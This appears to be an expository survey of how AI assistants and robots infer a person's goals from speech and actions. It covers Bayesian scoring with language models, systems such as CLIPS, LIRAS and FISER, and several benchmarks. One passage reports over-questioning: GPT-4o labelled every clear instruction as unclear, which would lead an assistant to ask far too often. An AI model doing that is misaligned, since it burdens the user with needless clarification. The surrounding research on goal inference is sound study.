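Suppose the principal is stirring a tomato sauce and says, "Can you bring me something sweet?" The robot's list of goals contains dessert, cocoa and crisps.

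### Scoring the wording

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, prompt a model to role-play as a person with a particular goal, then calculate how probable the principal's actual words would be from that person. (CLIPS scores wording in a similar way, starting from planned actions.) In this invented example, the three goals are equally likely beforehand, and the principal makes the same request in one of two ways:

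| Goal | "Can you bring me something sweet?" | "Might I trouble you for something sugary?" | Posterior after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 20 in a million | 20 in ten billion | 0.80 |
| Cocoa | 4 in a million | 4 in ten billion | 0.16 |
| Crisps | 1 in a million | 1 in ten billion | 0.04 |

The second wording is 10,000 times rarer than the first, regardless of what she wants. A sentence's probability depends on both its form and how common its content is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) notes that "He went to the store" should score higher than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. A robot that discarded every goal scoring below one in a million would have no goals left after the second request. Dividing each goal's score by the total for all goals solves this, because the factor of 10,000 is in every score and cancels.

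Nothing cancels if the language model reads the request and scores the names of the goals instead, since each name is a different string. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability between them, so the right answer can lose to a worse one. They correct for this by dividing each answer's score by how probable that answer was in the first place. Applied to goals, Bayes' rule gives

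$$\frac{P(g \mid u)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(u \mid g)}{P(u)}$$

Since $P(u)$ is the same for every goal, the corrected score should rank the goals in the same order as the role-play method, provided the language model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

Role-play also spares the designer from listing what else the principal could have said. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to one, and someone who wants cocoa will usually say "cocoa", which leaves less probability for "something sweet", so cocoa scores lower than dessert in the table. However, some commercial models don't return the probability of a chosen sentence. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) worked around this with GPT-4o by asking whether an utterance was likely or unlikely for a person with a given goal, and using the probability of the answer "likely". The model could reasonably answer "likely" for "something sweet" whether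 the person wants cocoa or dessert, so this score might barely separate the two.

Errors that differ between goals don't cancel. If the prompt describes one goal as "a sweet snack", the word "sweet" becomes more probable under that goal just because it is in the prompt. Small errors also multiply over a long sentence. If each word is 1.2 times too probable under one goal, a 20-word request favours that goal by a factor of 38.

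The choice of language model also matters. A *base model* has only learned to continue ordinary text, while a chat model has had further training to give good replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models for CLIPS because of their "more diffuse probabilities". A chat model may put nearly all its probability on one phrasing, so the phrasings people actually use can get tiny, erratic scores. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured a related effect on 22,267 factual questions. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, further training raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.017 to 0.264. This evidence is indirect, because answering a question differs from predicting how someone will word a request.

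Dividing by the total can also make a poor goal look likely, as it did for the robot that considered only tea and coffee. Ma and colleagues therefore add an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. If the only specific goals listed are cocoa and noodles and someone says "I'd like something refreshing", the words are more probable under the unspecified goal than under either specific one. The system then looks for new goals.

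### Proposing goals

A language model that reads a description of the kitchen might suggest that the principal wants sugar to make the sauce less sharp. Suppose it also supplies new priors, which take into account that she is cooking:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood (per million) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 0.2 | 20 | 0.58 |
| Sugar for the sauce | 0.6 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Cocoa | 0.1 | 4 | 0.06 |
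| Crisps | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Dessert is still ahead, because someone who wanted sugar would usually have said "sugar".

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system like this that uses actions as evidence. A language model writes 20 hypotheses about what a person likes and estimates the probability of each possible action under each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. In their first test, a diner walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that she prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The system gave this hypothesis a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o, the system's language model, gave it 1% when asked for the posterior directly. When the Japanese restaurant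 was open and she turned back anyway, the system gave the same hypothesis 0.3%.

A second test used seven language models and a fixed list of hypotheses. When code applied Bayes' rule, the results correlated with an ideal Bayesian calculation for all seven models. When the models applied the rule themselves, the correlation held for only three, and GPT-4o did about as well either way. The case for applying Bayes' rule in separate code has since weakened. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning steps, but that modern reasoning models compute exact posteriors when an exact formula exists. When these models can run code, they also approximate posteriors that have no such formula. A designer still has to consider which hypotheses and likelihoods go into the calculation.

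Gelpí and colleagues also tested a more open-ended case in which Carol wants to learn what food her colleague Alice likes. In three of four scenes, Alice eats something she wouldn't normally choose, for example because she is ill. The system gave 37% probability to the two hypotheses that named her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o on its own gave them 5% and gave 62% to plain or comfort food. The system did better because it estimated how likely someone with each taste was to choose each meal in that situation, since a sick person who loves Thai food may well order something plain.

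A proposer can bias the result simply by repeating itself. Suppose dessert and sugar are equally probable given all the evidence, but the language model suggests dessert 80 times in 100 and sugar 20 times. Counting suggestions would give dessert a probability of 0.8. The standard correction divides each suggestion's weight by $q(h)$, the probability that the proposer would suggest it:

$$w(h) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{evidence} \mid h)}{q(h)}$$

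Each dessert suggestion then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each sugar suggestion as 1/0.2 = 5, so both totals are 100. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in a system that instead keeps a list with equal priors, as Gelpí and colleagues' system did in its main tests. If "cake", "a pudding" and "dessert" are all on the list, dessert starts with three shares of the prior.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) applies a version of this correction to hypotheses written as English sentences. The test is based on Zendo, a game in which players try to work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, such as "the majority of blocks is red". The learner sees one arrangement that obeys the rule, builds seven more and finds out whether each obeys it, then judges eight new ones. The system keeps a small pool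 of candidate rules and gives shorter rules a higher prior. After each result, a language model rewrites the rules that fit worst, and the system reweights the whole pool.

This learner averaged 6.55 out of 8, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model playing alone. People seemed to treat rules as true most of the time instead of always. When the system did the same, its score fell to 5.35, but it predicted much better which cases people would find hard. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also found that the language models were good at proposing rules, but no more reliable than random guessing at proposing informative experiments. That gives a designer some reason to choose an assistant's clarifying questions by calculation, even if a language model words them.

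### Writing the model of the situation

The principal asks for something sweet and then stays at the stove. To weigh this evidence, the robot has to predict what someone with each goal would do next, which requires a model of the kitchen. A language model could write that model, specifying that sugar has to go in while the sauce is hot and that dessert has to wait until the table is clear. Suppose a planner using this model calculates that someone who wants sugar would stay at the stove 90% of the time, and someone with any other goal 30%. The posterior probability of sugar then rises from 0.35 to 0.62, and that of dessert falls to 0.34.

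Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built a system of this kind, called LIRAS. It takes a written description of a situation and a film of someone moving around a grid, and works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the environment as code, listing the objects, the facts that can hold and what each action does.
2. It writes a model of the person, including their possible goals, what they can see and which actions might be costly to them.
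3. A version of the model that accepts images reads each frame of the film, one grid cell at a time, to recover the states and actions.
4. An inverse planner, which uses the noisily rational rule, computes the posterior over the person's goals, beliefs and costs.

They tested it on two established experiments and several variants of the gem puzzle. In the food-truck experiment, a student walks around a campus where buildings can hide the trucks, and the observer judges both what the student wants and what they believe is there. In the astronaut experiment, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and the observer judges how tiring each terrain is and how valuable each package is. The figures are correlations with people's average judgments. The middle column is for the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, when it writes the same kind of code but then gives the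 answers itself, without the inverse planner.

| Task | LIRAS | Without the planner | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems: usual rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
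| Gems: keys open another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: principal and assistant | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

In the gem puzzles, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other. The planner made a large difference for the small language model. The comparison with o3 is closer, since o3 scored slightly higher in three rows. Newer models have overtaken o3, which dates from 2025.

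The row for reusable keys shows that a single sentence of description can change which goal is inferred. In one film, a player passes up some nearer keys and turns towards a blue key on the right. Under the usual rules, both people and LIRAS favoured gem B as the goal. If a key can open every door of its colour, the same blue key also gives access to gem A, and people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely. The other systems mostly still favoured B.

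LIRAS had considerable help with its models, since its instructions listed the available actions and the grid size, and it kept generating code until a version ran to the end. Code that runs can still describe the kitchen incorrectly. LIRAS also used only one generated model per film, so its posterior did not account for the possibility that the model was wrong. A system could generate several models and average over them, as it would with goals. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) treats the single model as a psychological hypothesis that each person imagines a situation in one particular way, and simulates different people by generating different programs.

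### Advice about how the world works

An instruction can also be evidence about the world itself. Someone who says "avoid yellow at all cost!" in a video game probably believes that yellow objects are deadly. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that draws this kind of conclusion. Its hypotheses are programs, each containing a game's rules and its conditions for winning and losing. For a theory $T$, experience $E$ and a message $L$,

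$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The learner estimates $P(E \mid T)$ by running each theory as a game and checking how often the game produces the events the learner has seen. To estimate $P(L \mid T)$, it gives a language model a description of the theory and has the model score how probable the exact message would be as advice to a new player. Even with only five kinds of object, there are more than $10^{20}$ possible theories, so the learner keeps 20 theories and revises them one rule at a time. The language model also helps with this search by answering multiple-choice questions about which rules the message suggests.

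Colas and colleagues compared this learner with 120 people on ten games in which players saw only coloured squares and had to work out the rules. A third of the people learned from experience alone, a third also got advice from an earlier human player, and a third got advice written by the computational learner. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the learner. In four of the games, players warned of a danger died 37% to 67% less often. The learner's advice helped people at least as much as human advice did.

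Most of the benefit to the learner came from better proposals. Using the message only as a likelihood raised learning speed, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.030 over experience alone. Letting the message guide the proposals as well added another 0.058. There are so many possible theories that a message making the right one more probable helps little until that theory is among the 20 candidates.

The learner benefited more from the language model's advice than from human advice, partly because the language model's scores describe its own way of writing exactly but a person's only roughly. People also wrote analogies, such as "orange is like terminator", and strategies, such as "take time to look for safe patterns", which don't correspond to any rule in the learner's programs.

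About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. One wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the learner who received it both avoided green completely for their first three attempts, while other players touched green blocks five times on average. Avoiding green kept them both from finding out that the warning was false. Colas and colleagues suggest that learners should also judge how reliable their advisers are.

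### What remains guaranteed

Even when the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule gives the right odds between any two listed goals if their priors and likelihoods are right, because the odds depend only on those numbers. In the kitchen example, dessert is ten times as probable as cocoa whether or not the sauce is on the list. But leaving the sauce off would have raised the robot's probability for dessert from 0.58 to 0.89, and the robot might not have asked.

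Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, used 30 multiple-choice questions to test how much accuracy depends on having the right answer among the candidates. Their newer method uses a language model to compare candidate goals in pairs, then counts the wins. It picked the right answer every time from 20 candidates that were certain to include it. When a language model supplied the candidates and the right answer could be missing, accuracy fell to 33%, and every other method they tried scored between 27% and 37%. They don't claim that their method is optimal or converges to the right goals.

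Approximate likelihoods weaken even the guarantee about odds. If each likelihood may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the odds between two goals may be wrong by a factor of 2.25 after one utterance. If the errors all point the same way, that factor can reach 58 after five utterances. Piriyakulkij and colleagues prove that their reweighting is correct on average for any number of rules in the pool, and a larger pool brings the result closer to the exact posterior. But the system's own prior and likelihood define that posterior, so a larger pool can't correct a language model's errors about how people talk.

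A list of goals in plain English at least lets someone find such mistakes. The principal could see that the robot is considering dessert, cocoa and crisps, and tell it about the sauce. A developer could notice that the language model has guessed someone's favourite food from a stereotype, a risk that Gelpí and colleagues raise. Ma and colleagues' system got high marks for interpretability, but the marking scheme explicitly penalised systems with no visible goals, so the comparison mostly confirms that the system displayed its goals. The list also doesn't show why the language model gave a goal its score.

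A person can read a hypothesis written in English and still interpret it differently from the system. In the Zendo experiments, a language model translates each English rule into code before the system checks it against the blocks. Someone who reads "wants something sweet for the sauce" may think of sugar, while the code for that hypothesis also accepts chocolate syrup.

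## Explicit inference compared with end-to-end language models

An end-to-end language model doesn't need a list of goals, in English or in code. It takes the principal's words and the rest of its context, such as a description of the kitchen and what she has just done, and produces a reply or an action. It learns this mapping in training, so no designer has to write down a prior, a likelihood or a choice set.

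The main attraction of an end-to-end language model is breadth. If the principal says "this sauce has gone a bit flat", the model may well suggest lemon juice, even though nobody listed acidity as a feature. It also has no hand-built parts to get wrong. An explicit Bayesian interpreter can be confidently wrong because of a missing feature, a badly guessed choice set or a β that is too high, and someone then has to notice and repair the fault. An end-to-end model can improve with further training, without anyone redesigning its hypotheses.

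An explicit interpreter can show its hypotheses before it acts, so the principal can correct them. A developer can use its probabilities to calculate how its choice would change if a mistake were more serious. The interpreter combines the principal's words and actions by a known rule, so a developer who finds an error can check whether it came from the prior, the likelihood or the costs. With an end-to-end model, the developer has the output and any reasoning the model wrote down, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

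Companies that build end-to-end models describe in prose how those models should treat a user's intentions. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects" when an instruction leaves them out. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, mentions "working to understand the user's goals" and clarifying uncertain details. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training.

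OpenAI's sentence about side effects describes a trade-off between the benefit of filling a gap and the harm of filling it wrongly, as an expected-reward calculation does. But it doesn't specify the probabilities or the size of the harms, so only experiments can show how well a model accounts for them.

### Tomcat in the key puzzles

*Theory of Mind in Action* tests Tomcat, a language model with a long prompt, on the same kind of gem puzzle used to test CLIPS. Each of its 20 scenarios pairs a new instruction with one of 16 grids from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Eight instructions are clear, six leave something out and six have more than one plausible meaning. In one scenario, the principal stands by a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" Two red doors block the way to her gem, so she needs two keys. The prompt gives the grid as text and describes how she moved. Tomcat must then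 explain what she wants and list the steps both should take.

The basic prompt contains the rules and two worked problems. Fifty-two students with science and engineering backgrounds received the same information, with animations in place of the text grids, and each completed ten scenarios. A fuller prompt contains seven examples with the reasoning written out and extra rules, such as one to infer the gem from her movement, her instruction and the grid.

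| | Right goal, basic prompt | Right goal, fuller prompt | Steps in the right order, basic prompt | Steps in the right order, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – | 71% | – |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 came close to human level when given the fuller prompt, but not when given the same information as people. The sample is also small, and GPT-4o leads DeepSeek-R1 by only one scenario in the second column.

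People did worst, at 56%, on a puzzle in which the principal walks towards a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" One red key is freely accessible and another is behind a blue door, and some people went for the one behind the door. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 solved this puzzle with the fuller prompt. But when the principal asked for "a red key for this door", DeepSeek-R1 brought only one key, and here its written explanation revealed the error, a false claim that walls blocked the way to the other.

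Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. The reported scores imply that GPT-4o with the basic prompt labelled all 20 as unclear, and that with the fuller prompt it still mislabelled five of the eight clear ones. An assistant that labelled instructions this way and asked a question about each one it considered unclear would ask far too often.

In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4V worked from a picture and gave the true gem a probability of only 0.29. That low score is poor evidence that end-to-end models can't make this kind of inference, because GPT-4o could usually identify the goal from a text grid once it was given examples of the reasoning.

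Tomcat's 85% and CLIPS's 0.74 aren't directly comparable, because both the instructions and the measures differ. The CLIPS figure is the average probability it gave to the true gem, in puzzles where several gems sometimes remain plausible. Tomcat's figure is the share of scenarios in which its single answer was right. An interpreter that gave the true gem a probability of 0.6 every time would score 0.6 on the CLIPS measure and 100% on Tomcat's. The study compared Tomcat with people, not with CLIPS, so it doesn't establish which method would do better on the same instructions.

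### When a question is worth five points

Bila and colleagues turned their block-building game into a benchmark called Build What I Mean, which measures whether a model asks at the right times. With 10 points won or lost on each structure and 5 lost for each question, a builder that guesses, and is right with probability $p$, can expect

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

If the builder asks and then builds correctly, it earns 10 − 5 = 5. Asking is therefore better when $20p - 10 < 5$, that is, when $p < 0.75$. Filling a gap from context is always right with Pragmatic Pia and right one time in three with Literal Lisa, so the builder should ask about all 12 of Lisa's gaps and none of Pia's.

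An explicit interpreter could learn this by counting. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of nine right guesses and one wrong, so $p = 0.9$. After three wrong guesses in a row with Lisa, $p$ falls to 9/13 = 0.69 and it begins to ask her. Her answers show whether its guess would have been right, so it can keep updating without risking more structures.

The table gives the average number of questions and the share of correct structures for three language models. The points are calculated from those averages, over all 40 instructions. The last three rows show hypothetical builders that follow a fixed rule and never make a building mistake.

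| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Right structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Always guesses from context | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini and Claude questioned both speakers about equally often, which wasted points with Pia. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but ended with a lower score because it spent about 119 points on questions.

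Poor decisions about asking explain only part of the shortfall. Gemini asked about nearly every gap and received the right answer each time, but still built about six of the 40 structures incorrectly. A builder that makes such mistakes should ask somewhat less. If it builds correctly with probability $r$ after an answer, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to $r - 0.25$. With $r = 0.9$, the break-even point is 0.65, so the builder should still ask Lisa.

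In a separate version of the game, the models couldn't ask questions and instead rated their confidence from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1 adapted most to the speaker. On incomplete instructions, its ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, while Claude's were only 0.1 lower. Yet GPT-5.1 hardly asked either speaker anything when questions were allowed. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every gap, so they can respond to the penalty without weighing it against the speaker's record.

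Pia and Lisa left out the same amount, but Pia was easier to follow because context correctly filled in what she left out. In their closing comments, all the models noted that Pia was easier to follow, but wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out more. An interpreter with the wrong explanation could adapt to Lisa and still not know which guesses to distrust.

People distinguished more between Lisa and Pia, though not sharply. In the original human experiment, participants could type questions but never got a reply. Forty of them asked at least one question, and as a group these forty asked Lisa questions on 37% of trials and Pia on 27.5%.

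### Decoding an intention from inside a model

An end-to-end model has no separate inference step, but it may still represent what the user wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for such a representation in six open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using messages in which someone shares something they have made. The messages come in pairs with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Earlier in the message, the sender either expresses pride, which means she wants recognition, or asks for blunt criticism, which means she wants an evaluation.

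Kwon trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the numbers inside a model just before it replies. On wordings the probe hadn't seen, it identified the intention every time in all six models, while a classifier given only the words of the message did no better than chance. When the sender only implied what she wanted, by mentioning that the object was a present for her mother or was going into a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time and the word-only classifier 65%.

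Three of the models often failed to act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, they withheld feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Kwon then *steered* the weaker models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity while they wrote. The pattern came from the same kind of classifier as the probe. Steering raised their figures to between 85% and 98% without any change to the prompt, but at that strength it could also override an explicit request for criticism.

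This resembles the gap between GPT-5.1's ratings and its questions in the block game. Improving a model's inference may not help much if the inference doesn't control what the model does. In CLIPS, the formula for choosing an action includes the posterior, so this particular gap can't arise.

The evidence about behaviour is narrow, however. Kwon also decoded a contrast between wanting support and wanting help, but tested the models' behaviour and the effects of steering only for the contrast between recognition and evaluation. The failures to act appeared only in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A probe also provides much less information than an explicit list of goals. It can show that "wants recognition" fits better than "wants criticism", but if the sender wanted to sell the birdhouse, this probe would still assign one of those two labels.

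### Inferring the goal before choosing an action

A designer can also train or prompt a model to name the goal first and plan afterwards. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) call their version FISER in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*. In their example, a woman who has been putting books into a box tells a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot first infers that she wants a book from the sofa, then works out how to fetch it.

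HandMeThat, the benchmark used to test FISER, is a set of household problems written in text. Level 1 instructions are unambiguous. At Level 2, the robot has to infer the person's goal from what she has been doing. At Level 3, it also has to consider what else she could have said. For example, if she asks for something "from the sofa" when there are books all over the room but only one coat, she probably means a book, because she wouldn't need to say where the coat is. At Level 4, the evidence leaves several possible answers, and the robot can only choose between them by knowing what people usually want.

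The first four rows of the table describe small models, with about 5 million parameters, that Wan and colleagues trained from scratch. The figures are success rates.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns actions only | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Also learns to name the task, trained as one model | 74% | 74% | 47% | 41% |
| Names the task, then plans, trained separately | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
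| Also names the person's wider aim, trained separately | 72% | 74% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with advice about the problems | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, names the task first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Naming the task first helped on every ambiguous level, but the models that did this also learned from labels giving the right task for each problem, which the actions-only model never saw. The second row separates out the effect of these labels. At Level 2, the whole gain of 19 points came from the labels, and none came from training the two parts separately. Separate training helped most at Level 1, where there is nothing to infer. GPT-4 Turbo gained 5 to 11 points on the ambiguous levels without extra training, although some of that gain may have come from having it reason in steps.

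The small models that name the task beat people at Levels 3 and 4, probably because they had trained on problems from the same source and learned what the simulated people in those problems tend to want. That prior might not hold in a real household.

FISER offers part of what an explicit interpreter offers, since a developer can inspect its guess. At Level 3, it named the right object in 76.5% of problems but succeeded in only 52.3%. In at least 24% of problems, then, it named the right object and still failed, so better inference about the object would not have fixed those cases. But FISER plans from a single guess with no probability attached. If tea seemed slightly more likely than coffee, it would plan for tea even when wrongly serving tea was a worse mistake than wrongly serving coffee.

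Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER's prompts with CEMIR, which adds an invented description and picture for each of the person's actions. They tested four models, from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5, on 400 HandMeThat problems. The two methods did not differ significantly in any of the 16 comparisons, one for each model at each difficulty level. With GPT-5, FISER succeeded 28.7% of the time and CEMIR 29.1%.

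Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this. CEMIR generates its descriptions and pictures from text the model already has, without access to the person's goal, so they are equally likely whatever she wants and shouldn't change the posterior. The choice of model mattered far more, since FISER's success rate with the smallest was 8.8%. Even GPT-5's success rate fell from 81% at Level 1 to 18% at Level 2. The study never had a model choose an action directly, so it can't show whether FISER's inference step helped. It also used different problems and prompts from Wan and colleagues, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be used to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4 Turbo.

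Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, test the inference step alone. In their motivating example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn. She didn't mention one of her goals because she was wrong about what the chatbot would do.

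They built 500 planning problems on this pattern, from five standard domains such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. A simulated person gives the robot only some of her goals and makes a plan based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. A language model sees the plan, the true situation and the stated goals, and has to name the rest. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told it to. The table shows how often two open models named every hidden goal and added no wrong ones:

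| | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Deliveries | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal with blocks but hardly helped Qwen outside that domain. It also made both models name more goals that the person didn't have. The share of Qwen's answers with at least one such goal rose from 11% before asking to 36% afterwards.

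The replies were partly to blame. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers. At other times it listed the goals, which left nothing to infer. A Bayesian interpreter could allow for a wrong reply by giving it some probability in the likelihood, as in the cupboard example, where one answer in ten is wrong. The language models had to judge for themselves how much to trust each reply. The test ends once the model names the goals, so it doesn't measure whether the model would act on them.

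### Newer models and missing details

The models in these studies are mostly one or more generations old. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, as assistants that control simulated homes, cars and phones. All of them work end to end, by calling the devices' functions and reading the results. On 2,560 tasks in everyday language, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 88.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0%.

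Zhu and colleagues also gave nine of the models the same 314 tasks in eight styles. Irrelevant remarks, such as a comment that a lamp looks old-fashioned, made little difference to most models, but leaving out details made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from about 81% to about 45% when the instructions were made less specific, for example by changing "set brightness to 20%" to "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer".

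That fall overstates how badly GPT-6 Astra interpreted the commands. A task counts as a success only if everything matches the original target, and no one could infer a target of 20% from "a little dimmer". The model's accuracy on individual device settings fell less, from about 98% to about 75%. The tools that Zhu and colleagues describe let an assistant query devices and report impossible requests, but not ask the user what she meant. An explicit interpreter would lack the same information. If the lamp is at 50%, the interpreter might spread its probability over settings from 20% to 45% and choose 35%, which this test would mark as wrong.

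Strong models also misread instructions that were complete. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 4.3% of tasks that asked for a list of items meeting some condition, while the older GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 85.5%. In 129 of its 132 failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra had the right list but submitted an extra answer, because it treated a value it had looked up along the way as something else the user had asked for. About three-quarters of its failures across the benchmark were problems with understanding the whole task and coordinating its parts.

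If the assistant had stated its interpretation before submitting anything, the user could have caught the extra answer. For the lamp, stating an interpretation first is hardly worth the trouble, because dimming it to 35% does no harm and she can say so if it is still too bright.
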